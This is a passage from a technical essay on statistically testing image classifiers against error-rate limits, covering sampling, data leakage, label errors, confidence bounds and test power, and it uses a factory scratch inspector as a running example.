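But successive images are nearly identical, and a network that misses a sign in one image because of glare will probably miss it in the next. If the network always got all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, the system would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent, but argues that assuming independence is harmless for setting a requirement as long as nobody relies on it in testing. This argument overrates the limit per image. A network could meet that limit and still miss far too many signs, so the system must also pass a test of whole approaches to a sign.

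How misses cluster can matter more than how many there are. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car followed another vehicle that it sometimes failed to detect. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only up to about 75%, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system that loses track of a stopped car after nine misses in a row and crashes after five more. A detector with a 5% miss rate could cause such a crash if it missed 14 frames in a row out of every 280, but not if it missed every twentieth frame.

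One solution is to set limits for both single images and sequences. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) does this for a system that brakes for pedestrians. The system's detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images. In 99% of sequences of five images, it must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. A detector that missed 7% of pedestrians at random would break this last rule, because it would miss a given pedestrian at least twice in 4.2% of sequences, and the rule allows only 1%.

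Stating a limit per hour also requires the number of encounters per hour, for example with obstacles on a track. Multiplying that number by the probability of missing a whole encounter gives the number of dangerous misses per hour. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of errors in single frames. The formula can vary with the conditions, so there is no fixed conversion factor.

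### Averages that hide a group

As with the doctor whose predictions could fail all her younger patients, a good average can hide a group that fares badly. Wiesbrock imagines a system that must detect people on railway tracks and may miss at most one in 100 million, or 10^-8. It misses people with light skin at a rate of 10^-10 and people with dark skin at a rate of 2 × 10^-8. If the two groups are equally large, the average is

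(10^-10 + 2 × 10^-8) / 2 = 1.005 × 10^-8.

Apart from a rounding difference, the system barely meets the limit of 10^-8, yet it is 200 times as likely to miss a person with dark skin. Wiesbrock considers this incompatible with the German constitution, which forbids disadvantaging anyone because of race. He concludes that the limit must apply to each group separately.

The same thing could happen with red and blue parts. If 4,000 of the year's scratched parts are blue and 1,000 are red, an inspector could miss two blue ones and eight red ones and still meet the overall limit of 0.2%, although its miss rate on red parts would be 0.8%. A customer who bought all the red parts would receive eight of the ten scratched parts that were missed.

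Separate limits make a test more expensive, since the tester needs enough scratched parts of every colour. The factory should therefore choose the groups in advance, from the law, its contracts and the risk analysis. Its full requirement could be:

*On parts within the technical limits, from a random sample of a year's production, the inspector shall miss at most 0.2% of the scratched parts of each colour and reject at most 0.1% of the sound parts. The tester shall demonstrate each limit at a confidence level of 95%.*

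### Failure rates in safety standards

Where a failure could injure someone, industry standards often supply the limit. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, defines four *safety integrity levels*, and a risk analysis determines which one a component needs. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, give the highest failure rates allowed at each level:

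| Level | Components in occasional use (failures per use) | Components in continuous use (failures per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 10^-1 | 10^-5 |
| 2 | 10^-2 | 10^-6 |
| 3 | 10^-3 | 10^-7 |
| 4 (highest risk) | 10^-4 | 10^-8 |

Some industries have their own limits on failure rates. Goldman and Tsotsos cite 10^-8 failures per driving hour for road vehicles and 10^-9 per flight hour for each key component of an aircraft. They contrast these rates with the best networks' error rate of about 1% on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if any of five guesses was right.

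The gap is real, but an error rate per image cannot be compared directly with a failure rate per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every wrong label caused a failure, a limit of 10^-8 per hour would allow an error rate of about 3 × 10^-13 per image, which is too low for any test before release to confirm. But most wrong labels cause no failure, because the classifier gets the next image right or nothing dangerous is nearby.

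### How other safeguards relax the limit

The classifier can be allowed more errors if the rest of the system catches some of them. Suppose an employee at the packing table catches half of the scratched parts that the classifier misses. The classifier could then miss 20 a year instead of 10, and its tolerated miss rate would rise to 0.4%. The factory would have to test the employee on parts the classifier missed, because their scratches may be unusually faint and harder to catch than scratches in general.

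*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates a similar factor for highway driving. Only 19.9% of severe perception errors could lead to a vehicle failure, since in the other cases the traffic posed no danger. Such errors could therefore occur about five times as often as the vehicle is allowed to fail. The calculation assumes that the miss rate doesn't depend on speed, which may not hold because a faster car has to react to objects farther away.

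Adding more classifiers can relax the limit much further, at least on paper. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, examined a driverless freight train that may overlook an obstacle at most 10^-7 times per hour, the limit for level 3. They assumed that an obstacle or a degraded camera image occurs twice a day. Their design has three modules with two detectors each, and the train brakes if any module disagrees with the others. If each detector misses 4% of obstacles independently, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%, and the hourly rate for all three is

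(2/24) × 0.0016^3 ≈ 3.4 × 10^-10,

about 300 times better than required. A single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10^-4 per hour (the paper has 6 × 10^-5, which doesn't follow from its own inputs) and would be far from acceptable.

All of this depends on the detectors failing independently. Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking this by comparing which pixels influenced each detector's answer. But two detectors can rely on different pixels and still both fail on an obstacle in poor light. Gleirscher and colleagues also note that the European railway standard accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against errors from imperfect training.

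In the factory, two classifiers that each missed 4% of scratches independently would both miss only 0.16%, which is within the limit. But the copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed shared at least two thirds of their errors. If the same were true of the factory's two classifiers, they would both miss about 2.7% of scratches, 13 times the limit. The second classifier would also add its own false alarms, since the factory would reject any part that either one flagged. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) calls how perception errors affect the safety of a whole system "an unsolved problem".

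### People as the yardstick

When no contract or standard supplies a number, human performance is an obvious substitute. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a requirement that a computer can check. If a change to an image, such as frost or blur, doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the classifier's either.

To find out how much change people tolerate, researchers showed about 2,000 participants pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car in them. The pictures had been altered in eight ways, and the amount of change was measured on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1. People's accuracy began to fall at 0.84 for frost and at 0.48 for random shifts in colour. Up to the threshold for each kind of change, a classifier must be at least as accurate on the altered pictures as on the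 originals. It must also keep giving the same labels, whether or not they are right, which a tester can check without knowing the true answers.

None of the 13 networks in the study met the requirements at 95% confidence, though the best network's accuracy fell by only 0.11 percentage points under added noise, from 99.70% to 99.59%. Even a network with no measured loss would have failed, because the rule allows no drop and the test adds a margin for chance. A requirement that permitted a small, stated loss would be easier to test and closer to what most users need.

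There are more basic objections to this way of setting requirements. The rule compares a classifier with itself, so one that is wrong on two thirds of the original pictures can pass if it does no worse on the altered ones. Hu and colleagues give this case as an example of a satisfied requirement. The human limits also depend on the pictures. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when the researchers used the small, blurry images of CIFAR-10. People who see a picture for a fifth of a second may also do worse than an inspector who can hold a part up to the light.

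The researchers also chose the settings for each change uniformly, though they acknowledge that heavy snow matters less in the tropics than elsewhere, so the result is not an error rate in use. It depends heavily on which changes the tester includes, as does any claim that machines see better than people. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) notes that networks had overtaken people on ordinary ImageNet photographs. But in its tests, which covered the full range from perfect images to unrecognisable ones, people were still ahead, and by more than earlier tests had suggested.

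Human performance may also be the wrong target. If the factory's inspectors miss 1% of scratches, they let 50 scratched parts through each year. A classifier that matched them would miss five times as many as the factory can accept.

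## Drawing the test images and settling their true labels

The two testers of Wiesbrock's classifier for cats and dogs measured 94% and 86% because they had the wrong mix of animals, but neither has to start again. Both can repair their figure by *reweighting*: they work out the accuracy for each group separately and then average the results, using the shares that the groups have in real use. With Germany's four cats for every three dogs, the calculation is

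4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%.

The tester who measured 94% had 900 cats but only 100 dogs, and those 100 now carry three sevenths of the weight. Her reweighted figure is therefore only about as precise as one from 335 images drawn at random, even though she used 1,000. Reweighting also corrects only the proportions of groups that somebody has listed. If she photographed all her dogs in daylight, it won't show how well the classifier handles dogs at night, and if she has no pictures of dogs at all, it can't estimate the classifier's accuracy on them.

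### Drawing parts from the production line

A random sample needs no such weights because it is *representative*, meaning that each condition appears in it about as often as in use. The factory can collect one because every part passes under the camera. A computer can number the parts, pick numbers at random and have a worker set aside the matching parts for inspection.

Under the factory's description of its application domain, the tester picks random moments and takes the next part each time. This gives every part an equal chance of being drawn only if parts arrive at regular intervals. If the line stops for ten minutes, every random moment during the stop leads to the same part, the first one out after the restart. That part may well be unusual, perhaps because it spent longer in the oven. The factory should change its description so that the tester draws random part numbers instead, which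 avoids the problem.

The test images should come from the whole year, because a sample from one week in June would miss seasonal changes. Only one part in 200 is scratched, so the factory would have to examine about 300,000 parts to find 1,500 scratched ones. It could examine fewer by searching first where errors are likely, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Choosing how many parts of each colour to test

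The factory's requirement sets a separate limit for each colour, but a random sample of 1,500 scratched parts would contain only about 300 red ones. The tester can solve this with *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the domain into groups, deciding how many images to take from each, and drawing them at random within the group.

Suppose the tester takes 750 scratched parts of each colour, and the inspector misses none of the blue ones and three of the red ones. Three misses in 1,500 looks like a miss rate of 0.2%. But 80% of the scratched parts in production are blue, so the estimate for the whole year is

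0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 0.08%.

The estimate for red parts alone is 0.4%, twice the limit. A random sample of the same size would probably have contained only one missed red part, too few to raise much suspicion.

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, use the same weighted sum for any number of groups. If all *n* images in a group pass, they set its error rate to 1/(*n* + 1) instead of zero as a precaution. For the 750 blue parts, that would be 0.13%. This is a rule of thumb for planning a test and does not replace a confidence bound.

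### Sampling from a model of the conditions

A railway has no stream of images of people on its tracks to sample. It could instead draw test cases from Wiesbrock's probability model of the conditions of use, which he calls a *probabilistically extended ontology*. An ontology here is a structured list of everything that can appear in an image, with each thing's properties and its relations to other things.

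The modeller first divides each property into a few ranges, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. Each combination of ranges describes one kind of situation. The modeller then states how often each value occurs. If three sevenths of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, one test case in seven should show a black dog. Some properties depend on others, as a person's height depends on age, and the modeller describes these links with simple functions. Software computes the probability of every combination and draws test cases with those probabilities. In a German railway project, a three-dimensional simulation turns the test cases into images, whose correct labels are known because the computer placed the objects.

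The modeller should keep dividing until the classifier is about equally likely to fail on any image within a combination. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

Wiesbrock and Großmann tested this idea with a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, such as their age group. Its developers reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. When the researchers chose all combinations of attributes equally often, as an engineer might when testing conventional software, they measured a clearly different accuracy. When they matched the frequencies of the single attributes instead, their result was much closer to the developers' figure. It hardly mattered whether they took those frequencies from the dataset or from public statistics and their own experience. Modelling the links between attributes brought the result closer still.

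The researchers drew all these test sets from the same collection of photographs used for training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can reproduce the mix of a known collection, which is easier than predicting the mix on an unfamiliar street. Simulated images are also a concern because a classifier may handle them differently from photographs. Nessler and colleagues accept synthetic images only in part, and only with a precise mathematical argument for the specific application.

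### Why a large collection can be worth little

The makers of most public image collections drew nothing at random. They listed some classes, often set a number of images for each, and filled the quotas from search engines or with their own cameras. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that such a collection can't support an estimate of the error rate, however large it is. Their argument rests on a formula for the average squared difference between the measured accuracy and the true one:

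mean squared error = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ².

Here N is the number of images in the conditions of use, n is the number in the test set, and σ² is the true accuracy times the true error rate. The important quantity is ρ, the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the classifier gets it right. ρ is positive if easy images are more likely to be included.

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 of a million images and ρ is 0.005, which sounds negligible. The mean squared error is then

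0.005² × 100 × 0.99 × σ² ≈ σ²/400.

A random sample of 400 images has the same mean squared error as these 10,000. In a population of a million images, chance alone produces a correlation of about 0.001. A correlation of 0.005 is five times as large, and mean squared error grows with the square of the correlation, so the error is 25 times as large.

The problem is worse when errors are rare. If the classifier is wrong on 1,000 of the million images, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten of them. A correlation of just 0.0032 in favour of easy images is enough to exclude all ten, and the classifier would appear perfect.

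Collecting more images of the same kind does not solve the problem. In an example from Goldman and Tsotsos with a correlation of 0.1, half of all existing images are only as informative as 100 random ones. Nobody can calculate the correlation from the test set, because that would require knowing how the classifier does on the images left out. Reweighting helps only if every image had some chance of selection, and a web search cannot find pictures that nobody has put online.

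This is a strong argument against treating a web collection as a sample of the world. But Goldman and Tsotsos go further and conclude that there is little statistical foundation for evaluating models on withheld test sets at all. That doesn't follow when the images are drawn at random, because the expected correlation is then zero, the formula reduces to the usual error of a random sample, and population size hardly matters. They grant this themselves for a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. Such a collection can represent the hospital's future X-rays if these change little from year to year, but using it for other hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

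The scratch inspector is in the same position as the hospital. Goldman and Tsotsos regard such cases as exceptions and recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. In the factory, this might show that the network relies on the warm light of the repair bench, but it would not produce a miss rate to compare with the 0.2% limit.

### Leaks between training and testing

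Even a random sample gives a false result if information about it has reached the classifier during training, a problem called *leakage*. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case involving a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers randomly split 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, using 80% for training and 20% for checking the result. Many patients therefore had images in both sets, and the network could recognise the patient instead of the disease. When the developers later kept each patient's images in the same set, the measured performance fell.

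Parts from one production batch can share a flaw in the paint, so the factory may need to keep whole batches, not just all photographs of one part, on the same side of the split. Leakage can also happen when the images are prepared. If the engineers adjust the brightness of all photographs using an average that includes the test images, they have used the test images in development.

A computer can easily find exact copies, but near-duplicates are harder to find. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) traced images in one collection back to their originals in ImageNet by shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels and measuring the correlation between the small versions. A correlation above 0.95 indicated an unchanged copy, and one between 0.6 and 0.95 an altered version. This works for varied photographs from the web, but two different blue parts under a fixed factory camera may look almost identical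 at that size, so the tester should rely on part numbers instead.

Leaked images make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a quarter of the 1,500 scratched parts in a test had also appeared in training, and the network had memorized them. Only the other 1,125 would measure how well it detects scratches on new parts. With no misses among these, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.27%, so the factory can no longer claim to meet its limit of 0.2%.

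### Fixed test sets and repeated attempts

Nessler and colleagues want the tester to draw the images after training has ended. They reject the convenient alternative, in which a certifying body tests every supplier's classifier on the same carefully built set of scratched parts. Once such a set has commercial importance, they argue, nobody can rule out that some information about it leaks into training. In their view, fixed public sets are useful for comparing research methods but can't show that a particular classifier is fit for a particular job.

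A fixed test set can mislead even if suppliers never see the images. A classifier with a miss rate of 0.2% has about a 5% chance of missing none of 1,500 scratched parts. If a supplier submits 20 versions with this miss rate and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 64%. The versions would probably share many errors, which lowers this figure, but the supplier would still be choosing a version for its luck, since all 20 have the same miss rate.

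Researchers had tuned their networks on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years. To find out how much damage this repeated use had done, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took candidate images from the original sources, followed the original instructions and again had people pick out the correct ones. The new test sets contain 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

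Every network did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best network for CIFAR-10 went from 98.4% to 95.5% accuracy, so its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

Overuse of the old images is an unlikely cause. Each point of progress on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the networks barely changed. If the newer networks had merely adapted to the old images, their lead over older networks should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues note that reuse might still have caused a similar drop in accuracy for all networks. Such a drop would matter to a factory that needs to know a miss rate rather than a ranking.

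### Same recipe, different difficulty

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they demonstrated how easily this can happen. For ImageNet, they showed each candidate image to at least ten paid online workers and recorded the share who accepted it as an example of its class. They then built three test sets from the same candidates and removed wrong labels by hand.

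| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who accepted an image | Change in average accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares measured for the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accepted by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest shares in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The rule for choosing images thus moved the average accuracy by 14 points, although all three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from one source.

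The set in the first row was meant to match the original in difficulty. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that it did not, because of a subtle statistical error. Ten workers give only a rough measure of how clear an image is. They compare this to searching a pile of coins for ones that always land heads. If each coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time. In the same way, some unclear candidates won the approval of most of their ten workers by luck. The old ImageNet images had already passed a selection, so many fewer of them owed their approval to luck.

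Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. On average, 85.2% of them accepted an old image and 80.7% a new one, whereas the new images had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. A simpler correction left 4.6 points. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) offers another explanation, linking the drop to photographs that show several valid objects.

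So most of the drop is probably weak evidence about how well the networks handle new photographs. The size of the effect matters more to a tester than its cause. Careful researchers followed a documented procedure and still produced a harder test than they intended. The factory avoids this problem if it draws parts from the line and keeps every one of them in the test. If workers discard blurred photographs because they can't label them, the test becomes easier than the real task. They should keep each photograph and inspect the part itself to label it correctly.

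### When the recorded answer is wrong

A *label error* is a wrong recorded label for a test image. Suppose the scratch inspector is wrong on 0.1% of parts, while the people who label the test images are wrong on 1%. Among 10,000 images, the classifier then makes about 10 errors and the people make about 100. If these errors fall on different images, the classifier's answers will differ from the recorded labels on about 110 images, so its error rate will appear to be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

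The assumed 1% of wrong labels is below the average found in widely used test sets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten of them and found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels and people checked them, so the true share is higher if the algorithm missed any wrong labels. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models, but it can still change the result of a test against a fixed limit, which depends on the error rate itself.

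ImageNet is in a worse state. After the partial relabelling by Kisel and colleagues, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had all 50,000 images in its usual test set relabelled from scratch. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reports that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One photograph labelled "pier" showed a suspension bridge. Another, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

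Labeling mistakes matter more as classifiers improve. According to Guo, Vasudevan and colleagues found in 2022 that roughly half of the errors still counted against the best ImageNet models were not real errors. On CIFAR-10, Guo compared the official labels with about 50 human votes per image and found that 0.8% of the labels differed from the most common vote. The best classifier in the study also disagreed with 0.8% of the official labels. We can't use such labels to tell whether a classifier is wrong on 0.8% of images or on 0.1%.

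Wrong labels are also more common in challenge sets, which researchers build from images that classifiers fail on. Guo examined the 1,892 test images that 66 networks trained on ImageNet all got wrong. Of those that the new annotation could settle, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% were the kind of hard image that researchers want for a challenge set, with a correct label, a single labelled object and no correct answer from any network.

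The largest Perception Encoder model gets roughly 550 photographs in ImageNet-A wrong. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 photographs in ImageNet-A have wrong labels, so label errors could account for most of those failures, and the labels of the photographs it gets wrong are worth rechecking.

### Checking every disagreement

With only 110 disagreements in 10,000 images, the factory can examine each one, which is called *adjudication*. An experienced inspector looks at the part itself under good light and decides whether it is scratched. The inspector shouldn't know the classifier's answer, because it could sway the decision. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators suggestions from several models. They hid the models' names, but still list this influence as a weakness of their work.

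Volkov and colleagues point out that a majority vote reduces random slips but not mistakes that all the voters tend to make, so adding more votes does not always help. They cite a finding that, for classes that are hard to tell apart, one expert's label is better than the average of ten labels from untrained workers.

The people also need a definition precise enough to apply. Volkov and colleagues studied ImageNet's problems beforehand, wrote guidelines and trained seven annotators, but still had to revise the guidelines repeatedly as new questions came up, such as whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. They first asked for every visible object, but the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. They then limited the task to objects that people notice at once, and began a second pass through the images with the final rules. The factory should expect similar questions about dust,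 dents and scratches under the paint, and should settle them on practice parts before the test begins.

Vision-language models can help find suspicious labels. When GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators about difficult images in an earlier case study, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time. Guo asked two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge labels and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. The table compares their judgments with the new human annotation of ImageNet.

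| Images | Share of rejected labels that were really wrong | Share of wrong labels that the models found |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen because classifiers failed on them | 86% | 68% |
| Chosen at random | 68% | 47% |

On a sample from ImageNet-A, the two models found only one of the 14 labels that a human annotator considered wrong. The models can help testers choose which labels to check first, but relying on them alone would leave many wrong labels in the test.

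Some labels will remain uncertain even after a careful look. Guo's annotator could not decide on 60 of 200 images from ImageNet-A, so Guo also calculated the share of wrong labels with all 60 counted as correct (7%) and with all 60 counted as wrong (37%). If the factory has to prove that its classifier meets a limit, it should count every undecided part as a classifier error.

### Errors that nobody disputes

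If testers recheck only the images where the classifier disagrees with the recorded label, the measured error rate can only fall or stay the same, because each check either confirms an error or removes one. They will miss the images where the classifier and the label are wrong in the same way. To find these, they also have to check a random sample of the images where the two agree.

Suppose the auditor examines 3,000 of the 9,890 agreements and finds no error. The upper bound on the rate of hidden errors is still about 0.1% at 95% confidence. That is as large as the error rate the factory is trying to measure, so the true rate could be twice the measured one. Bounding the hidden errors at 0.01% would require auditing about 30,000 images without finding an error, three times as many as the test contains.

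Even relabelling ImageNet twice has not settled its true labels. Volkov and colleagues drew boxes around the objects in every image, while an earlier project called ReaL asked people to accept or reject labels that models had proposed. Guo found that the two agree for only 86% of the images on whether the original label is right. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of images according to Volkov and colleagues' annotations, and for 15.7% according to ReaL's.

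Hidden errors are most dangerous for the miss rate, because faint scratches are hard for both people and classifiers to see. Suppose inspectors label 300,000 random parts, of which 1,500 are scratched, and overlook 15 of the scratched ones. If the classifier overlooks the same 15 and no others, the record will contain 1,485 scratched parts and no misses. The classifier's true miss rate is 1%, five times the limit. The 15 parts are among the 298,515 labeled sound, and an audit of 3,000 of these has an 86% chance of finding none of them.

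A larger audit by the same inspectors wouldn't help much either, since they would probably overlook the same faint scratches again. The factory needs a method that doesn't miss the same scratches, such as a scanner that measures surface height. If scanning 300,000 parts is too expensive, the factory can at least measure how often its inspectors miss scratches. Guo tested the annotator in a similar way, with images whose correct labels were already known, and found that the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels. The factory could scan a few thousand parts and mix the ones that have faint scratches into the inspectors' normal work. If the inspectors overlook 1% of all scratches, the factory can't use their labels alone to prove that a classifier misses no more than 0.2%.

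## How many images are needed, and what a result proves

Once the tester has drawn the images and settled their labels, the result depends on how many images the classifier labelled and how many it got wrong. The tester must choose the number of images in advance, based on the tolerated error rate, the confidence level and the number of errors the test allows.

### A test that forgives no errors

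The simplest test passes a classifier only if it makes no errors at all. Suppose the classifier's true error rate is exactly the tolerated rate, p0. It gets one random image right with probability 1 − p0, and *n* independent random images with probability (1 − p0)^n. A worse classifier is even less likely to get through. To keep the risk of a wrong pass at or below α, the tester needs

(1 − p0)^n ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0).

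For small error rates, ln(1 − p0) is almost exactly −p0, and ln 0.05 is about −3. At 95% confidence, the test therefore needs roughly 3/p0 images.

| Tolerated error rate | Images without an error, 95% confidence | Images without an error, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,301 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Lowering the maximum error rate tenfold requires ten times as many images, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

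The scratch inspector is allowed to miss at most 0.2% of scratched parts. To show that it meets this limit, it has to catch 1,497 scratched parts in a row, about as many as a random sample of 300,000 parts contains. The limit on false alarms is 0.1%, so it also has to pass 2,995 sound parts in a row, which are easy to find. The separate limit for each colour is harder to test. Production yields only about 1,000 scratched red parts a year, so collecting 1,497 of them takes 18 months, even if the factory finds every one.

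### When the classifier makes errors

In 1934, Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an exact bound that works for any number of errors. If the classifier made *k* errors on *n* images, the tester raises the assumed error rate *p* until *k* or fewer errors would be just unlikely enough:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i) = α.

The solution for *p* is the upper confidence bound. With no errors, the sum has one term and the bound is 1 − α^(1/n), the zero-error formula solved for the error rate. For 1,497 scratched parts, two misses give a bound of 0.42%, and five give 0.70%.

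Schweighofer and colleagues give an example with easier numbers. A classifier must be right at least 90% of the time, and in the test it is right 94% of the time. With 100 test images, this doesn't prove that it meets the requirement. A classifier that is right exactly 90% of the time would make six or fewer errors in 11.7% of such tests, which is more than the 5% that the tester is willing to risk. With 200 images, being right 94% of the time means making 12 errors. A classifier that is right exactly 90% of the time would make 12 or fewer in only 3.2% of tests, so the tested classifier passes. It would have failed with 13 errors.

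Tests of very accurate classifiers usually produce few errors or none, so the tester should use the exact bound rather than a simpler formula based on the bell curve. The first of Wiesbrock's two sample-size formulas is of the simpler kind. It uses the interval p̂ ± z × √(p̂/n), where p̂ is the measured error rate and z depends on the confidence level. This works well when there are dozens of errors. But if the classifier makes no errors, p̂ and the width of the interval are both zero, so a single correct answer would seem to prove that the classifier is perfect.

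Failing the test doesn't prove that a classifier is unfit. If the inspector misses one of the 1,497 scratches, its measured miss rate is 0.07%, a third of the limit, but the bound is above 0.2%, so the inspector fails. It would take at least seven misses to prove at 95% confidence that its true miss rate exceeds the limit. With one to six misses, the test can't show at that confidence whether the true rate is above or below the limit.

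The same asymmetry appears when an auditor tries to prove a violation. *Picture the Epsilon* (Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues, 2026) examined whether software that alters faces still reveals who is in the picture. The researchers made all their choices on development images, then ran the test once on reserved images. If the result doesn't prove that the software reveals too much, they consider the audit inconclusive rather than evidence of privacy.

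### How often a good classifier fails

The *power* of a test is the probability that a classifier which really is good enough passes it. The zero-error test has very little. Consider false alarms, where the limit is 0.1%, and suppose the inspector's true rate is 0.05%, half of what the factory allows. The chance that it gets through 2,995 sound parts without an error is

0.9995^2,995 ≈ 22%.

A classifier with half the maximum allowed error rate would fail the test more than three times out of four. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about 0.0075%, one thirteenth of the limit.

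Allowing some errors increases the test's power, but the test then needs more images to keep the risk of a wrong pass at 5%. The *acceptance number* is the most errors a classifier can make and still pass.

| Acceptance number | Images needed for a limit of 0.1% | Power if the true rate is 0.05% | Power if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
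| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 57% | more than 99% |
| 12 | 19,439 | 82% | more than 99% |

Testers often aim for a power of 80%. If the classifier's true error rate is half the tolerated rate, this takes a test of about 20,000 images that allows up to 12 errors. That is more than six times as many images as the zero-error test needs. If the true rate is a tenth of the tolerated rate, a test that allows one error is enough. The developer should estimate the true error rate on validation images before choosing a test. If it is close to the tolerated rate, improving the classifier may take less work than enlarging the test.

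For missed scratches, the limit is twice as high, so the test needs about half as many images. An acceptance number of 12 still requires 9,718 scratched parts, almost two years' supply. The factory can realistically run only the small test, and the inspector has an 80% chance of passing it only if it misses less than one scratch a year, although the requirement allows ten.

Low power also makes a pass less convincing. Suppose 100 suppliers each submit a classifier, and 90 of the classifiers have a miss rate just above the limit while ten have half the tolerated rate. The zero-error test will pass about 4.5 of the unfit classifiers and 2.2 of the good ones, so about two thirds of those that pass are unfit. The larger test will pass about 4.5 unfit classifiers and eight good ones. Both tests limit the risk that an unfit classifier passes to the promised 5%, but the probability that a classifier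 which passed is unfit also depends on the test's power and how good the candidates were.

### Which risk α stands for

Schweighofer and colleagues also use α for the risk of passing a classifier that should fail. Their *null hypothesis*, the assumption they keep unless the data refute it, is that the classifier isn't good enough, and α is the risk of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis.

Wiesbrock starts from the opposite assumption. His second formula takes as its null hypothesis that the classifier is good, with an error rate *p* of about half the tolerated rate:

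n ≥ (z(1−α) × √(p(1−p)) + z(1−β) × √(p0(1−p0)))² / (p − p0)².

Here z(1−α) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The risk of failing a good classifier is α, and the risk of passing a bad one is β. The formula is correct, but it can mislead people who use the customary values of 5% for α and 20% for β. With a limit of 0.1% and a true error rate of 0.05%, those values give 16,064 images and an acceptance number of 12. A classifier whose error rate is exactly at the limit would then pass about 19% of the time.

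A certifier should swap the two limits, allowing a 5% risk of a wrong pass and a 20% risk of a wrong failure. The formula then gives 20,053 images. The acceptance number is still 12, but the risk of a wrong pass falls to about 4%. Using 4,000 fewer images would make that risk almost five times as high. Readers of a test report should therefore check which error its 5% refers to before looking at the number of images.

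### Checking the result before the test is over

The exact bound is unreliable if the factory checks the result as it comes in and stops as soon as it is good enough, which it may want to do because labelling scratched parts is expensive. The classifier passes when the bound falls to 0.2%, which can first happen after 1,497 scratched parts if it has missed none. With one miss, the next chance comes after 2,371 parts, and with two, three or four misses, after 3,146, 3,875 or 4,575 parts. A classifier with a miss rate of exactly 0.2% has a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points, but a 12% chance of passing at one of the five. *ACTIS* (2026), which describes a system for filtering data with AI models, calls this the "peeking problem" and notes that the risk of a wrong verdict approaches 100% if checking continues indefinitely.

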